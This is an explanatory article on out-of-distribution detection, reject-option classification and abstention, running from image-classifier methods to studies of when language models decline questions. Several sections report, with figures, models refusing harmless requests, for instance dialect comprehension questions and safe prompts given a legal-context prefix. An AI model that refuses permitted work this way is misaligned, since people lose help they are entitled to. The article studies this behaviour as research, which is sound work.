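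1. Take the deployed classifier, its training data and a batch of unlabelled new inputs.
2. Train a second classifier to agree with the first on the training data but to disagree with it as often as possible on the new batch.
3. Count how often the two disagree on the batch.
4. Repeat the procedure with batches of ordinary inputs held back from training, and raise an alarm if the new batch produces unusually many disagreements.

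The second classifier can't easily contradict the original on an ordinary chest X-ray, because doing so would usually also change its answers on similar training images, where the two must agree. If an X-ray is unlike anything in the training set, the second classifier can give the opposite answer with almost no effect on its answers for the training images. The original classifier's answer on such an X-ray depends on how it happened to extrapolate.

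Suppose that in 95% of runs on batches of 50 ordinary X-rays, the second classifier disagrees with the first on 3 to 8 of the images. If it disagrees on 21 of 50 X-rays from another hospital, the test raises an alarm. If the other hospital's machine only adds a border that doesn't affect the classifier's predictions, the number should stay near the ordinary range, even though a detector of visual change could tell the two hospitals' X-rays apart perfectly.

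The published experiments used batches of 10 to 50 inputs, small enough for a hospital to collect quickly. The new inputs need no labels, but the developer needs the original training data and enough computing power to train more classifiers for each test. Someone also has to decide how to group the inputs, because mixing one faulty scanner's images with those from nine good ones would hide most of the evidence.

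An alarm is only indirect evidence of mistakes. The original classifier may have extrapolated correctly on all 21 X-rays, and checking this would require correct labels for some of them. A batch of new-class inputs could also raise an alarm, since the training data do not determine their answers either. Because the test applies to the whole batch, it can't replace a familiarity score for deciding about one patient. If the system answers while the batch is filling, up to 50 people may receive a result before the test can run.

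## Setting the threshold and choosing the response

To use a familiarity score in a working system, a developer has to pick a threshold and decide what happens to refused inputs. Both decisions depend on how often each kind of input arrives, which AUROC and FPR95 don't measure.

### One day of 10,000 inputs

In a hypothetical example, a system receives 10,000 inputs in one day. Of these, 8,000 are ordinary familiar inputs, 1,900 are familiar inputs with a changed appearance, and 100 come from new classes. The developer has set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, so the system refuses 400 of them. It also refuses 950 of the shifted inputs and 60 of the new ones. Of the 1,410 refused inputs, only 4.3% were inputs from new classes.

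The developer could instead set the threshold to accept 95% of all familiar inputs, including the shifted ones. The system would then refuse 495 familiar inputs and, say, 25 new ones.

| Threshold accepts 95% of | Familiar refused | New refused | New share of refusals | New missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 1,350 | 60 | 4.3% | 40 |
| All familiar inputs | 495 | 25 | 4.8% | 75 |

The catch rates are assumptions, and a developer would have to measure them for a real detector. But inputs from new classes would be a small share of the refusals under most plausible rates, because they are rare. Even if the first threshold refused only 5% of the shifted inputs and still caught 60 inputs from new classes, those 60 would make up 11% of the refusals.

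Moving to the second threshold avoids 890 reviews but lets through 35 more new-class inputs. If those are the only errors that matter, the move is worthwhile unless one miss is worse than about 25 extra reviews. However, the system also answers 855 more familiar inputs, and it will get some of them wrong. If it mislabels 30% of them, the move adds about 292 wrong answers in total, and it is worthwhile only if one wrong answer is less bad than about three extra reviews. So the choice between the thresholds depends heavily on whether the developer counts the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs.

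### Refusing when an answer costs more than a review

A developer can make the same comparison for each input. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimal rule for rejecting inputs, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version. Suppose a wrong answer costs c_error, a refusal costs c_refuse and a correct answer costs nothing. The expected cost of answering is the probability of an error times c_error, so the system should refuse when

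P(error | x) > c_refuse / c_error.

If a wrong answer costs five times as much as a review, the system should refuse any input with more than a 20% chance of error. The costs determine this limit, and the limit determines what share of inputs the system refuses.

An answer can be wrong because the input belongs to a new class, or because the input is familiar and the classifier mislabels it:

P(error | x) = P(new | x) + (1 − P(new | x)) × P(wrong | familiar, x).

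Compare two inputs:

| Input | P(new) | P(wrong if familiar) | P(error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo, possibly a wolf | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145 |
| Blurred photo, almost certainly a dog or cat | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.314 |

With a limit of 0.2, the system answers the first input and refuses the second, which is probably familiar but riskier to answer. A perfect new-class detector would rank the two in the opposite order.

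The two errors may also have different costs. If answering a new-class input costs c_new and mislabelling a familiar one costs c_wrong, the system should refuse when

c_new × P(new | x) + c_wrong × (1 − P(new | x)) × P(wrong | familiar, x) > c_refuse.

If c_wrong is 1 and c_new is 10, the expected loss from answering is 1.045 for the possible wolf and 0.494 for the blurred photo, so the wolf becomes the riskier input. The order changes when c_new is about 3.1 times c_wrong.

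Under this rule, as under the failure target, a change in appearance matters only if it makes an error more likely. But the rule can't be applied to images from an untested scanner, because nobody has measured P(wrong | familiar, x) for them.

Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. For example, a classifier might estimate a 10% chance of error for a group of horse photos when the true rate is 25%. With a single limit of 20%, it would accept those photos, but with a stricter limit for horses, it could refuse them. A developer could also set a separate limit for images from a particular scanner, given enough labelled examples from it.

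### SIRC: adding a second score to softmax

The decomposition suggests using one score for new classes and another for mistakes on familiar inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, combine the two in a method called SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination). Its first score, S₁, comes from the softmax probabilities and is good at catching the classifier's mistakes. The second, S₂, comes from the features and should be lower for new classes. With the maximum softmax probability as S₁, the combined score is

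S(x) = −(1 − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))).

Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average of S₂ on familiar data, and b to one divided by that standard deviation. The exponential is therefore small for most familiar inputs, so softmax determines the ranking. As S₂ falls below a, the exponential grows quickly and lowers the combined score.

Suppose S₂ averages 10 on familiar data with a standard deviation of 2, so a = 4 and b = 0.5. Two inputs both have a top probability of 0.9. The first has an S₂ of 10 and scores −0.1 × 1.05 = −0.105. The second has an S₂ of 2 and scores −0.1 × 3.72 = −0.372, the same score as an input with an average S₂ and a top probability of 0.65.

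Xia and Bouganis tried two versions of S₂. One is the total size of the features, and the other is the negative of the residual, the part of the features outside the main directions of variation in the training data. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with each threshold set to accept 95% of correctly labelled familiar photos. The last column averages nine sets of new-class images.

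| Score | Mislabelled familiar photos accepted | New-class images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC, softmax and residual | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| SIRC, softmax entropy and residual | 54.0% | 30.1% |

Energy and ViM accept fewer new-class images than softmax, but they accept many more of the classifier's mistakes. SIRC, which adds a second score to softmax, matches or beats them on new classes without accepting many more mistakes. Across three network designs, adding the second score lowered the AUROC for separating correct answers from mistakes by less than 0.2 points.

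The average combines very different results for different types of input. Adding the residual to softmax cut the share of random-noise images accepted from 56.8% to 11.0%, and of textures from 36.6% to 19.8%. For new ImageNet classes similar to the trained ones, the share barely changed, from 59.7% to 60.0%. SIRC therefore helps with inputs like the page of text, but probably not with the wolf.

A related weakness is that its formula gives a product of zero, the highest possible score, whenever the top softmax probability is exactly 1, no matter how unusual the features are. A wolf that the classifier confidently labels "dog" can therefore pass.

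Xia and Bouganis also varied the share of new-class inputs and the relative weight of the two errors. Plain softmax did best when mistakes on familiar inputs made up most of the total penalty, and other methods caught up as new-class errors became more common or were weighted more heavily. With only 1% new-class inputs, as on the invented day, plain softmax could well be the better choice unless misses carry a very heavy penalty. But the experiments leave out shifted familiar inputs, which make up 19% of that day, so they can't confirm this. If a sketch has an unusual residual, SIRC will lower its score even when the classifier labels it correctly.

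### The plug-in rule: adding the two costs

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, first derive the best possible refusal rule and then replace its unknown quantities with estimates. Let c_in be the cost of refusing a familiar input and c_out the cost of accepting a new-class one. Mislabelling an accepted familiar input costs 1 − c_in − c_out. If p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and new-class inputs, the best rule refuses when

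(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − max P(y|x)) + c_out × p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c_in.

This is the earlier cost rule in another form, except that refusing a new-class input now carries no penalty. The first term covers mislabelling and the second covers new classes. Setting c_out to zero gives Chow's rule, while making c_in and c_out sum to one gives a pure new-class detector.

A threshold on softmax alone cannot always replace this rule. Narasimhan and colleagues give an example in which the known classes are always equally likely. With three known classes, the maximum softmax probability is then 1/3 for every input, whether the chance of a new class is 10% or 90%, so a softmax threshold would have to accept every input or refuse every input. They add that the largest logit can also fail because it, too, contains no information about the new classes.

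Their "black-box" version uses two existing scores. Let s₁ be the maximum softmax probability and s₂ an estimate of p_in/p_out, so that both are higher for safer inputs. The system refuses when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × s₁ − c_out / s₂ < 1 − 2c_in − c_out.

With c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.3, the limit on the right is 0.3:

| s₁ | s₂ | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.475 − 0.030 = 0.445 | answer |
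| 0.95 | 1 | 0.475 − 0.300 = 0.175 | refuse, probably a new class |
| 0.60 | 20 | 0.300 − 0.015 = 0.285 | refuse, probably a mistake |

Unlike SIRC, which multiplies its two parts, this rule adds them, so a low enough s₂ can cause a refusal even when the softmax probability is 1. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the errors in the two estimates bound the rule's extra loss compared with the best possible rule. This guarantee is weaker in practice because the scores they use for s₂, such as feature size and the residual, were not designed to estimate a ratio of densities.

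That choice made a large difference in the experiments. The table gives the average penalty across different refusal rates for a network trained on ImageNet, and lower is better. Half of the test images came from new classes, and accepting one of those carried three times the penalty of mislabelling a familiar image.

| New-class images | Softmax | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual | Plug-in, feature size |
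|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Places | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

A better formula can't make up for a poor second score. The plug-in rule had the lowest cost on five of the eight sets tested when it used the residual, but it did worse than plain softmax on all eight when it used feature size. On CIFAR-100, however, the feature-size version did well on textures (0.241, against 0.350 for softmax in the same test) and the residual version did badly (0.461).

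### Estimating the ratio from incoming data

Narasimhan and colleagues also learn the density ratio from unlabelled deployment inputs. They train one output to classify labelled inputs and another to tell those inputs apart from the deployment mixture. The second output estimates p_mix/p_in, which still has to be corrected for the familiar inputs in the mixture. If a share π of the mixture is familiar, then

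p_out / p_in = (p_mix / p_in − π) / (1 − π).

To find π, they use a small set of inputs known to be familiar. For these, p_out is zero, so the average of p_mix/p_in equals π. If that average is 0.9 and a new photo has a ratio of 2.9, the corrected ratio is (2.9 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 20, so the photo is 20 times as likely among new-class inputs as among familiar ones.

On CIFAR-100, this version usually did best when the new-class images in the deployment data came from the same dataset as the new-class images in the test. When they came from a different dataset, the black-box versions often did better. The method will also count familiar inputs as new-class inputs if they have shifted in a way the labelled data don't cover, such as when the mixture contains sketches and the labelled data don't. SCONE's margin was designed to avoid this problem.

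*Know When to Abstain* (2025) compares how likely an input is among the model's correct predictions with how likely it is among its wrong ones, whatever caused the errors, instead of dividing inputs into familiar and new. This works well when the goal is to refuse inputs the model would get wrong, because a sketch is grouped with the correct predictions if the model labels it correctly and with the wrong ones if it doesn't. It does not help someone who needs to know which refused inputs show new classes.

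### Setting costs and review budgets

Many organizations can't put a price on each error but do know how many cases their staff can review. Narasimhan and colleagues allow for this by minimizing

(1 − c_fn) × (share of familiar inputs accepted and mislabelled) + c_fn × (share of new-class inputs accepted),

while limiting the share of all inputs refused. If reviewers can take 500 of the 10,000 daily inputs, the limit is 5%. The cost of a refusal then becomes whatever value brings the total to 500.

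The weight c_fn applies to shares of each group, not to individual inputs, so its effect per input depends on the size of the groups. In a test with equal numbers of familiar and new-class inputs, a c_fn of 0.75 makes one accepted new-class input count as much as three mislabelled familiar ones. On the invented day, familiar inputs outnumber new-class ones by 99 to 1, so the same setting makes one accepted new-class input count as much as 297 mislabelled familiar ones. To keep the ratio at three to one, the developer would have to set c_fn to about 0.03.

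### Updating the threshold from human answers

A system can use reviewers' labels to adjust its threshold. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a system in which an expert labels the inputs that the detector refuses. The system uses these labels to adjust the threshold, to accept as many familiar inputs as possible while keeping the share of new-class inputs accepted below a chosen limit. Refusing every input would also meet the limit, but an expert would then have to examine them all.

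Reviewers who see only refused inputs can't tell how many new-class inputs the system accepted. On the invented day, the first threshold accepts 8,590 inputs, of which 40 come from new classes. A random check of 500 accepted inputs would find only two or three of those 40 on average, so estimating the miss rate precisely takes many checks.

*ASAT* (2025) updates both the score and the threshold, and gives a statistical guarantee on the share of new-class inputs accepted. The guarantee assumes that the experts are right and that the new-class inputs keep coming from the same distribution. It may fail if a different kind of new class starts to arrive, so the paper suggests detecting the change and restarting the procedure. The guarantee also covers only semantic shift, not noise or changes in resolution.

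*CHILD* (2026) applies the idea to medicine, with a strict limit on how often the system can ask a physician. If the limit is 2% of 10,000 cases, the system can ask about 200 of them, and it must decide whether to ask as each case arrives. The physician gives a diagnosis or judges whether the case is within the model's intended scope, and the system uses the model's list of classes to convert that answer into familiar or new. This division of work is sensible because a physician can recognize a collapsed lung without knowing which labels the model was trained on. However, the experiments used existing dataset labels in place of physicians' answers, so the results don't show how delays or disagreements would affect the method.

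### Why one score cannot choose the response

A blurred dog photo and a wolf photo might both get a score of 3. A system that has only the score must treat them the same way, although the dog photo needs to be retaken and the wolf needs a new label. Using different responses for different score ranges would work only if each cause produced scores in its own range, but the scores overlapped heavily in the earlier tests.

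Keeping several measurements separate can help. For instance, if only SEM's style term is low, it would make sense to check the camera or the source before asking someone to define a new class.

The best response depends on both the cause and what the system can do about it.

| Likely cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Changed appearance that the classifier handles well | A dog sketch, after good results on labelled sketches | Answer |
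| Poor recording of something still available | A blurred photo on a production line | Retake the input, with different sensor settings if possible |
| Repeated change that causes mistakes | X-rays from a new hospital | Send cases to a person for now, collect labels, then adapt the model and test it again |
| New class | A wolf | Send it to a person to label, and add the class if it matters and recurs |
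| Familiar but ambiguous | An animal that could be a dog or a cat | Get another view or ask a person |
| Irrelevant input | A page of text | Reject it and ask for a suitable input |

It makes sense to retake the photo first, because this is often easy and nobody has to review the second photo if it gets a normal score. If the score stays low, a person can label the input. If the label matches the classifier's answer, the refusal was a false alarm. If the label is a different class on the classifier's list, the classifier made a mistake, and if it is not on the list, the input belongs to a new class. Counting these outcomes by camera or hospital shows where adaptation would help.

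It is risky to adapt the model before anyone has checked the refused inputs. If the model retrains on its own answers and has labeled some wolves "dog", it will learn to repeat that error with more confidence.

### Naming the type of shift

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to identify the type of shift automatically. They also prove that a single score can have exactly the same distribution on two different streams of inputs. For example, suppose dogs and cats are equally common among the training photos with a score of 5. If one stream has more dogs at that score and another has more cats, a detector using only the scores can't tell the streams apart.

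This proof doesn't show that new classes in particular are impossible to identify, because the streams it constructs contain only inputs that could already occur in training. The argument also works for a list of several numbers if different pictures can share the same list. The experiments support the approach more strongly than the proof does.

Their method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. It works as follows:

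1. Train the diffusion model on familiar images.
2. Add several different amounts of noise to a new image, and have the model remove the noise each time.
3. Compare the images before and after denoising, using measures of pixel differences, structure, visual similarity and texture, along with the stability of the network's internal features.
4. Combine all the measurements into one list and use it to identify the type of shift.

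For the last step, Jaziri and colleagues either trained a small classifier on labelled examples of each type or grouped the lists without labels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the types were flipped photos, partly blacked-out photos, photos with small changes made to mislead a classifier, butterflies, and handwritten digits. With ImageNet, they were difficult ImageNet photos, corrupted photos, new classes from ImageNet-O, CIFAR-10 pictures, and handwritten digits. The table gives the share of images assigned to the right type. Random guessing among five equally common types would be right 20% of the time.

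| Measurements used | CIFAR-10, with labels | CIFAR-10, without labels | ImageNet, with labels | ImageNet, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 52.9% | 49.4% | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| Ten existing scores together | 70.8% | 49.1% | 33.7% | 23.4% |
| DISC | 71.3% | 51.2% | 62.0% | 47.8% |

On CIFAR-10, a developer with labelled examples could nearly match DISC's accuracy by combining ten existing scores. DISC has a large advantage only on ImageNet. Some of that advantage may come from image format, since small CIFAR-10 pictures and handwritten digits have textures unlike those of ImageNet photos. In the separate test of detecting unfamiliar images, a texture measure alone separated CIFAR-10 pictures from ImageNet photos with an AUROC of 95.6%, while the full method reached only 65.8% on ImageNet-O.

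DISC also takes more computation than an ordinary score because it denoises each image several times. A system could limit the extra computation by running DISC only on refused inputs.

The types in these tests are particular datasets and alterations, so the figures don't show how accurate a two-way choice between covariate and semantic shift would be. That choice could be easier, because confusing a flipped photo with a blacked-out one would no longer count as a mistake. The classifier trained on labelled examples also has to assign every image to a type it has seen, even if the real cause is different.

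When new classes are rare, a person should check the inputs labelled "new" before anyone adds a class to the model, even if the labelling method is accurate. Suppose a method correctly labels 90% of each kind of refusal at the first threshold on the invented day. It would label 54 of the 60 new-class inputs "new", but also 135 of the 1,350 familiar ones, so only 29% of the inputs labelled "new" would come from new classes.

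## Applying the distinction to language models and learned goals

In text, a covariate shift changes how someone writes a request but not the right response. The request may be in another dialect or language, contain spelling mistakes, or arrive as a table instead of a sentence. A semantic shift brings a new topic, a new intent or a new kind of request. A flight-booking assistant should treat "wheres my fligt" like "Where is my flight?", but a correctly spelled request for a meal voucher may be something its developers never trained it to handle. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that language models are somewhat resilient to mild changes in writing but can misinterpret requests with unfamiliar vocabulary, styles or structures.

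A chat model has no fixed list of labels, and it normally declines in words instead of comparing a score with a threshold. The closest equivalent to an input from a new class is a request that has no correct answer as asked, because a fact is missing, a premise is false, or nobody knows the answer. The two are only loosely similar, since a question can be unanswerable even if its topic was common in training.

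### When the wording changes the task

A sketch of a dog still shows a dog, but a small change to a question can change what counts as a correct reply.

| Original prompt | Changed prompt | Correct reply to the changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who won the 1998 men's football World Cup? | who won the mens footbal world cup in 98?? | France, as before |
| Who won the 1998 men's football World Cup? | Who won the men's football World Cup? | Depends on the year, so ask which one |

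The second change alters fewer characters, but it is the only one that makes the question ambiguous. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) builds test pairs the same way, by removing the phrase that limits the question to a single answer and keeping the rest as similar as possible.

Researchers can also change the task by accident. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested five versions of each type of objection a user might make to a model's answer. Models abandoned their answers 0.9% of the time with one version and seemed to do so 25–30% of the time with three others. Those three left out the explicit request to reconsider, so the models often responded to the objection itself. For example, when told that their friends disagreed, they replied that they had no friends. Such replies made up 50–99% of the apparent withdrawals,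 depending on the model.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that when the retrieved evidence was neutral, an insistent user raised abstention by 41.3 percentage points for gpt-oss, while a confident earlier answer from the assistant lowered it by 31.9 points for Gemma. The insistent user also asked the model to confirm a claim, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of that request from the effect of pressure.

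### Detectors for text classifiers in 2021

Earlier research mostly avoided this difficulty by using classifiers with fixed labels. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides a text's features into semantic ones, which depend on the label, and background ones, which do not. For a classifier of positive and negative reviews, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. Replacing movie reviews with book reviews is a background shift, which is close to covariate shift.

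They compared two families of detectors. Calibration methods use a classifier's confidence, in this case the maximum softmax probability of a RoBERTa model. Density methods estimate how probable the text itself is. For these they used GPT-2, a small language model, trained further on the familiar texts. The density score for a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words) is

S(x) = (1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

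Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens keeps long texts from scoring low just because of their length. If GPT-2 gives every token a probability of 0.1, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, at any length.

Arora and colleagues make the same independence assumption as SEM. Under this assumption, the background cancels out of p(y|x), so it should not affect a classifier's confidence. It remains in p(x), so both shifts should affect the density score. The table gives AUROCs for some of their 14 dataset pairs.

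| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Main shift | Softmax | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 topics | News, 36 other topics | Semantic | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| Wikipedia, 4 classes | Wikipedia, 10 other classes | Semantic | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| Short movie reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 57.5 | 98.7 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from other genres (MNLI) | Background | 75.6 | 96.7 |
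| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs from another domain (RTE) | Background | 76.5 | 68.0 |

Softmax did better on both semantic pairs, and density did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs. With only two semantic pairs, there is much less evidence about semantic shift than about background shift.

The classifier trained on movie reviews labelled 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of the movie reviews. But an AUROC of 98.7 means a density rule that accepts 95% of movie reviews would refuse at least 74% of the business reviews. If the purpose is to refuse new classes or wrong answers, nearly all of those refusals are false alarms. Arora and colleagues suggest that when a model already copes well with a background shift, adapting it may be more useful than detection.

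Repetition can also easily distort the density score. When the phrase "and true is true" appeared five extra times in one of the two sentences, the score's AUROC was 19.6, because GPT-2 assigned the repetitive text a higher probability than ordinary text.

The 2021 categories don't always match the ones used for the dog sketch. Arora and colleagues count movie reviews edited to reverse their sentiment as semantic shift, although the correct label is still either "positive" or "negative". They say the two shifts often occur together, and they classify each pair of datasets by the more prominent one.

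### Does rewording make models decline?

In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues tested 13 models on reworded questions. One language model wrote the new versions, and two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. Human annotators compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92–98% of them asked the same thing, depending on the dataset. The researchers turned off random sampling, so differences between replies came from the wording. The table shows how often some of the models declined to answer short factual questions from SimpleQA.

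| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 24.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 57.5% | 54.9% |

Ten of the 13 models refused more often when questions were reworded, but not all of the extra refusals were harmful. GPT-4o's wrong answers fell by 5.3 points and its correct answers by 2.4, so on balance about two thirds of its extra refusals replaced wrong answers. These averages leave out changes on individual questions. GPT-4o's results differed between versions for 34% of the questions, for example when it answered one version correctly and declined another.

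Faghih and colleagues also asked models to write their own paraphrases before answering, and report that this improved performance for six of seven models. For GPT-3.5, it cut refusals from 51.3% to 19.4% and raised correct answers from 9.2% to 12.3%. But wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, which is a bad result for anyone who uses refusal to prevent mistakes.

These models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is more scattered. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, found one model that refused 6 of 50 harmless comprehension questions in Iraqi dialect and none in Modern Standard Arabic. The model's provider labelled the refusals as cybersecurity restrictions. This is a clear false alarm on a covariate shift, but the other 26 systems did not refuse any of the questions.

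Changing the language had little effect in *HealMed* (2026), which counted explicit refusals of medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions overall, none in English or German and 2% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none.

The stated context made a much larger difference for some small models. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), adding a supreme-court prefix raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of German prompts about violence from 13% to 54%. The prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that sound harmful but are safe to answer. Gemma 4 E4B's refusal rate rose from 4% to 8%, while Qwen 3's stayed near zero. These results show that wording can make models refuse safe requests, but the effect varies too much between models for a developer to assume a typical size.

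### Do models decline unanswerable questions that look ordinary?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions had unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, missing context, unclear intent or answers that depend on personal opinion. One example gives a dog's medicine dose per kilogram, but not her weight, and asks how much to give her.

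Some of the questions are maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. "Anna has three boxes of 12 pens. How many pens does she have?" would become "How many pens does she have?" The remaining sentence looks like an ordinary exam question, but the prompt is shorter, so its form has changed a little too.

The share of unanswerable questions that models declined ranged from nearly all on one dataset to nearly none on another. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on maths and science. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally register whether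 a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped.

A language model classified the replies and matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between results are unreliable. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides newer, better-controlled evidence. The researchers wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers, each with the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version, they replaced the correct answer with another wrong one and left the question unchanged. Eight recent models answered each version three times.

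When the correct answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, two Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, three Claude models 36–49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The largest increases, 11.1 points for Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, were the only statistically significant ones. Abstention therefore depended far more on the model than on whether the correct answer was available.

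Abstaining on an answerable question was not always a mistake, because the questions are specialized and a model that doesn't know the answer may be right to abstain if the aim is to avoid errors. Wilcox and colleagues also used language models to write and check the questions, so some of the options marked wrong may be defensible.

The rules for declining can affect whether a model declines as much as the question does. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 flawed beam problems under the ordinary instructions. Those instructions let it decline only the whole problem, so rejecting the invalid answer meant withholding three valid ones. It rejected 10 after the researchers reworded the rule, and 14 when it could decline each answer separately.

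*DeclineCraft* (2026) measures both errors with questions about web pages published after the models' training data ends. Without retrieved documents, GPT-5 mini abstained on 43.0% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 76.0% of the answerable ones. One round of document retrieval raised these rates to 70.3% and 97.6%. Repeated retrieval raised attempts to 99.1% but lowered correct abstention to 52.7%. Models also often declined by disputing the question's premise, so a tester has to decide whether that counts as abstaining.

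### Separating form from answerability

A detector can seem to recognize unanswerable questions when it is only recognizing their style. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) found this problem in SelfAware, a popular test set. A simple classifier that used only the words in each question, ignoring their order, separated answerable from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 87%.

He then used CREPE, which contains real questions from one Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. On these, the same kind of word-based classifier reached only 59%. Five models' confidence in their own answers gave AUROCs of 49–58%, so they were about as confident on questions with false premises as on sound ones. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations did better, at 69–73%. The models had 2 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

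When instructed to look for false premises, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that the activation-based detector flagged, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. The instruction mostly made the model challenge more questions, and the detector helped limit those challenges to false premises.

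*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that four of seven models explicitly contradicted factual errors less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English.

None of these studies varies wording and answerability independently in one experiment. Faghih and colleagues change the wording of questions without making them unanswerable, while Wilcox and colleagues remove the answer without changing the wording. A full test would take pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, rewrite both in the same dialect, and compare four refusal rates. An invented result shows what it could reveal:

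| Question | Usual wording | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 5% declined | 40% declined |
| Unanswerable | 10% declined | 45% declined |

Here dialect adds 35 points to the refusal rate and unanswerability only 5. The model would be refusing the sketch and answering the wolf.

### Systems that learn a goal from examples

A system can also learn from examples what it should try to achieve. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveys research on how to keep such systems acting in line with their operators' interests. Two of its proposals deal with cases that the examples don't settle.

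Under the first, inductive ambiguity identification, the system asks for guidance when the training data fit several goals. The LessWrong page *inductive ambiguity* illustrates this with photos meant to teach a classifier to recognize tanks. If the photos with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, the examples fit "tank", "cloudy" and "dim picture" equally well. A photo of a tank in sunshine separates these possibilities, so the system should ask which one people meant.

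A talk on the same research, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), connects the problem to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. In a simple version, the system keeps every rule that fits the examples. It acts when the rules agree and asks for the correct answer when they disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so with N rules, one of them correct, the system needs at most N − 1 answers. If none of the rules is correct, the system can act wrongly without asking.

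The second proposal is for the system to learn conservative concepts and act only on typical instances of them. A robot told to throw away rubbish would bin things that closely resemble the rubbish in its examples and leave borderline cases alone. This is meant to stop the system from satisfying the literal goal in a strange way nobody intended.

### A cleaning robot under red light

Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations in ordinary light to put wrappers and bottle caps in the bin. One evening it enters a familiar room lit by a red lamp. The wrapper on the floor still belongs in the bin. The next day, the robot enters an ordinary-looking room in daylight, where there is a hearing aid on the floor. Nobody has taught the robot what to do with a hearing aid, but it looks much like the small plastic things the robot has learned to throw away.

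A novelty trigger might stop the robot whenever a camera image has a familiarity score below 5. An ordinary room might score 9, the red room 3 and the room with the hearing aid 8. The robot would stop in the red room but keep working in the other room and throw away the hearing aid.

A robot that looks for ambiguity would compare the rules that fit its demonstrations:

| Rule | Wrapper in red light | Hearing aid in daylight |
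|---|---|---|
| Bin any small piece of plastic | bin | bin |
| Bin packaging but leave devices | bin | leave |
| Bin packaging, but only in ordinary light | leave | leave |

With only the first two rules, the robot cleans the red room and asks about the hearing aid, as its owner would want. With all three, it asks in both rooms. Asking about the light is reasonable, because a red lamp could mean someone is developing photographs and doesn't want to be disturbed. Once the owner says the light doesn't matter, the robot can discard the third rule.

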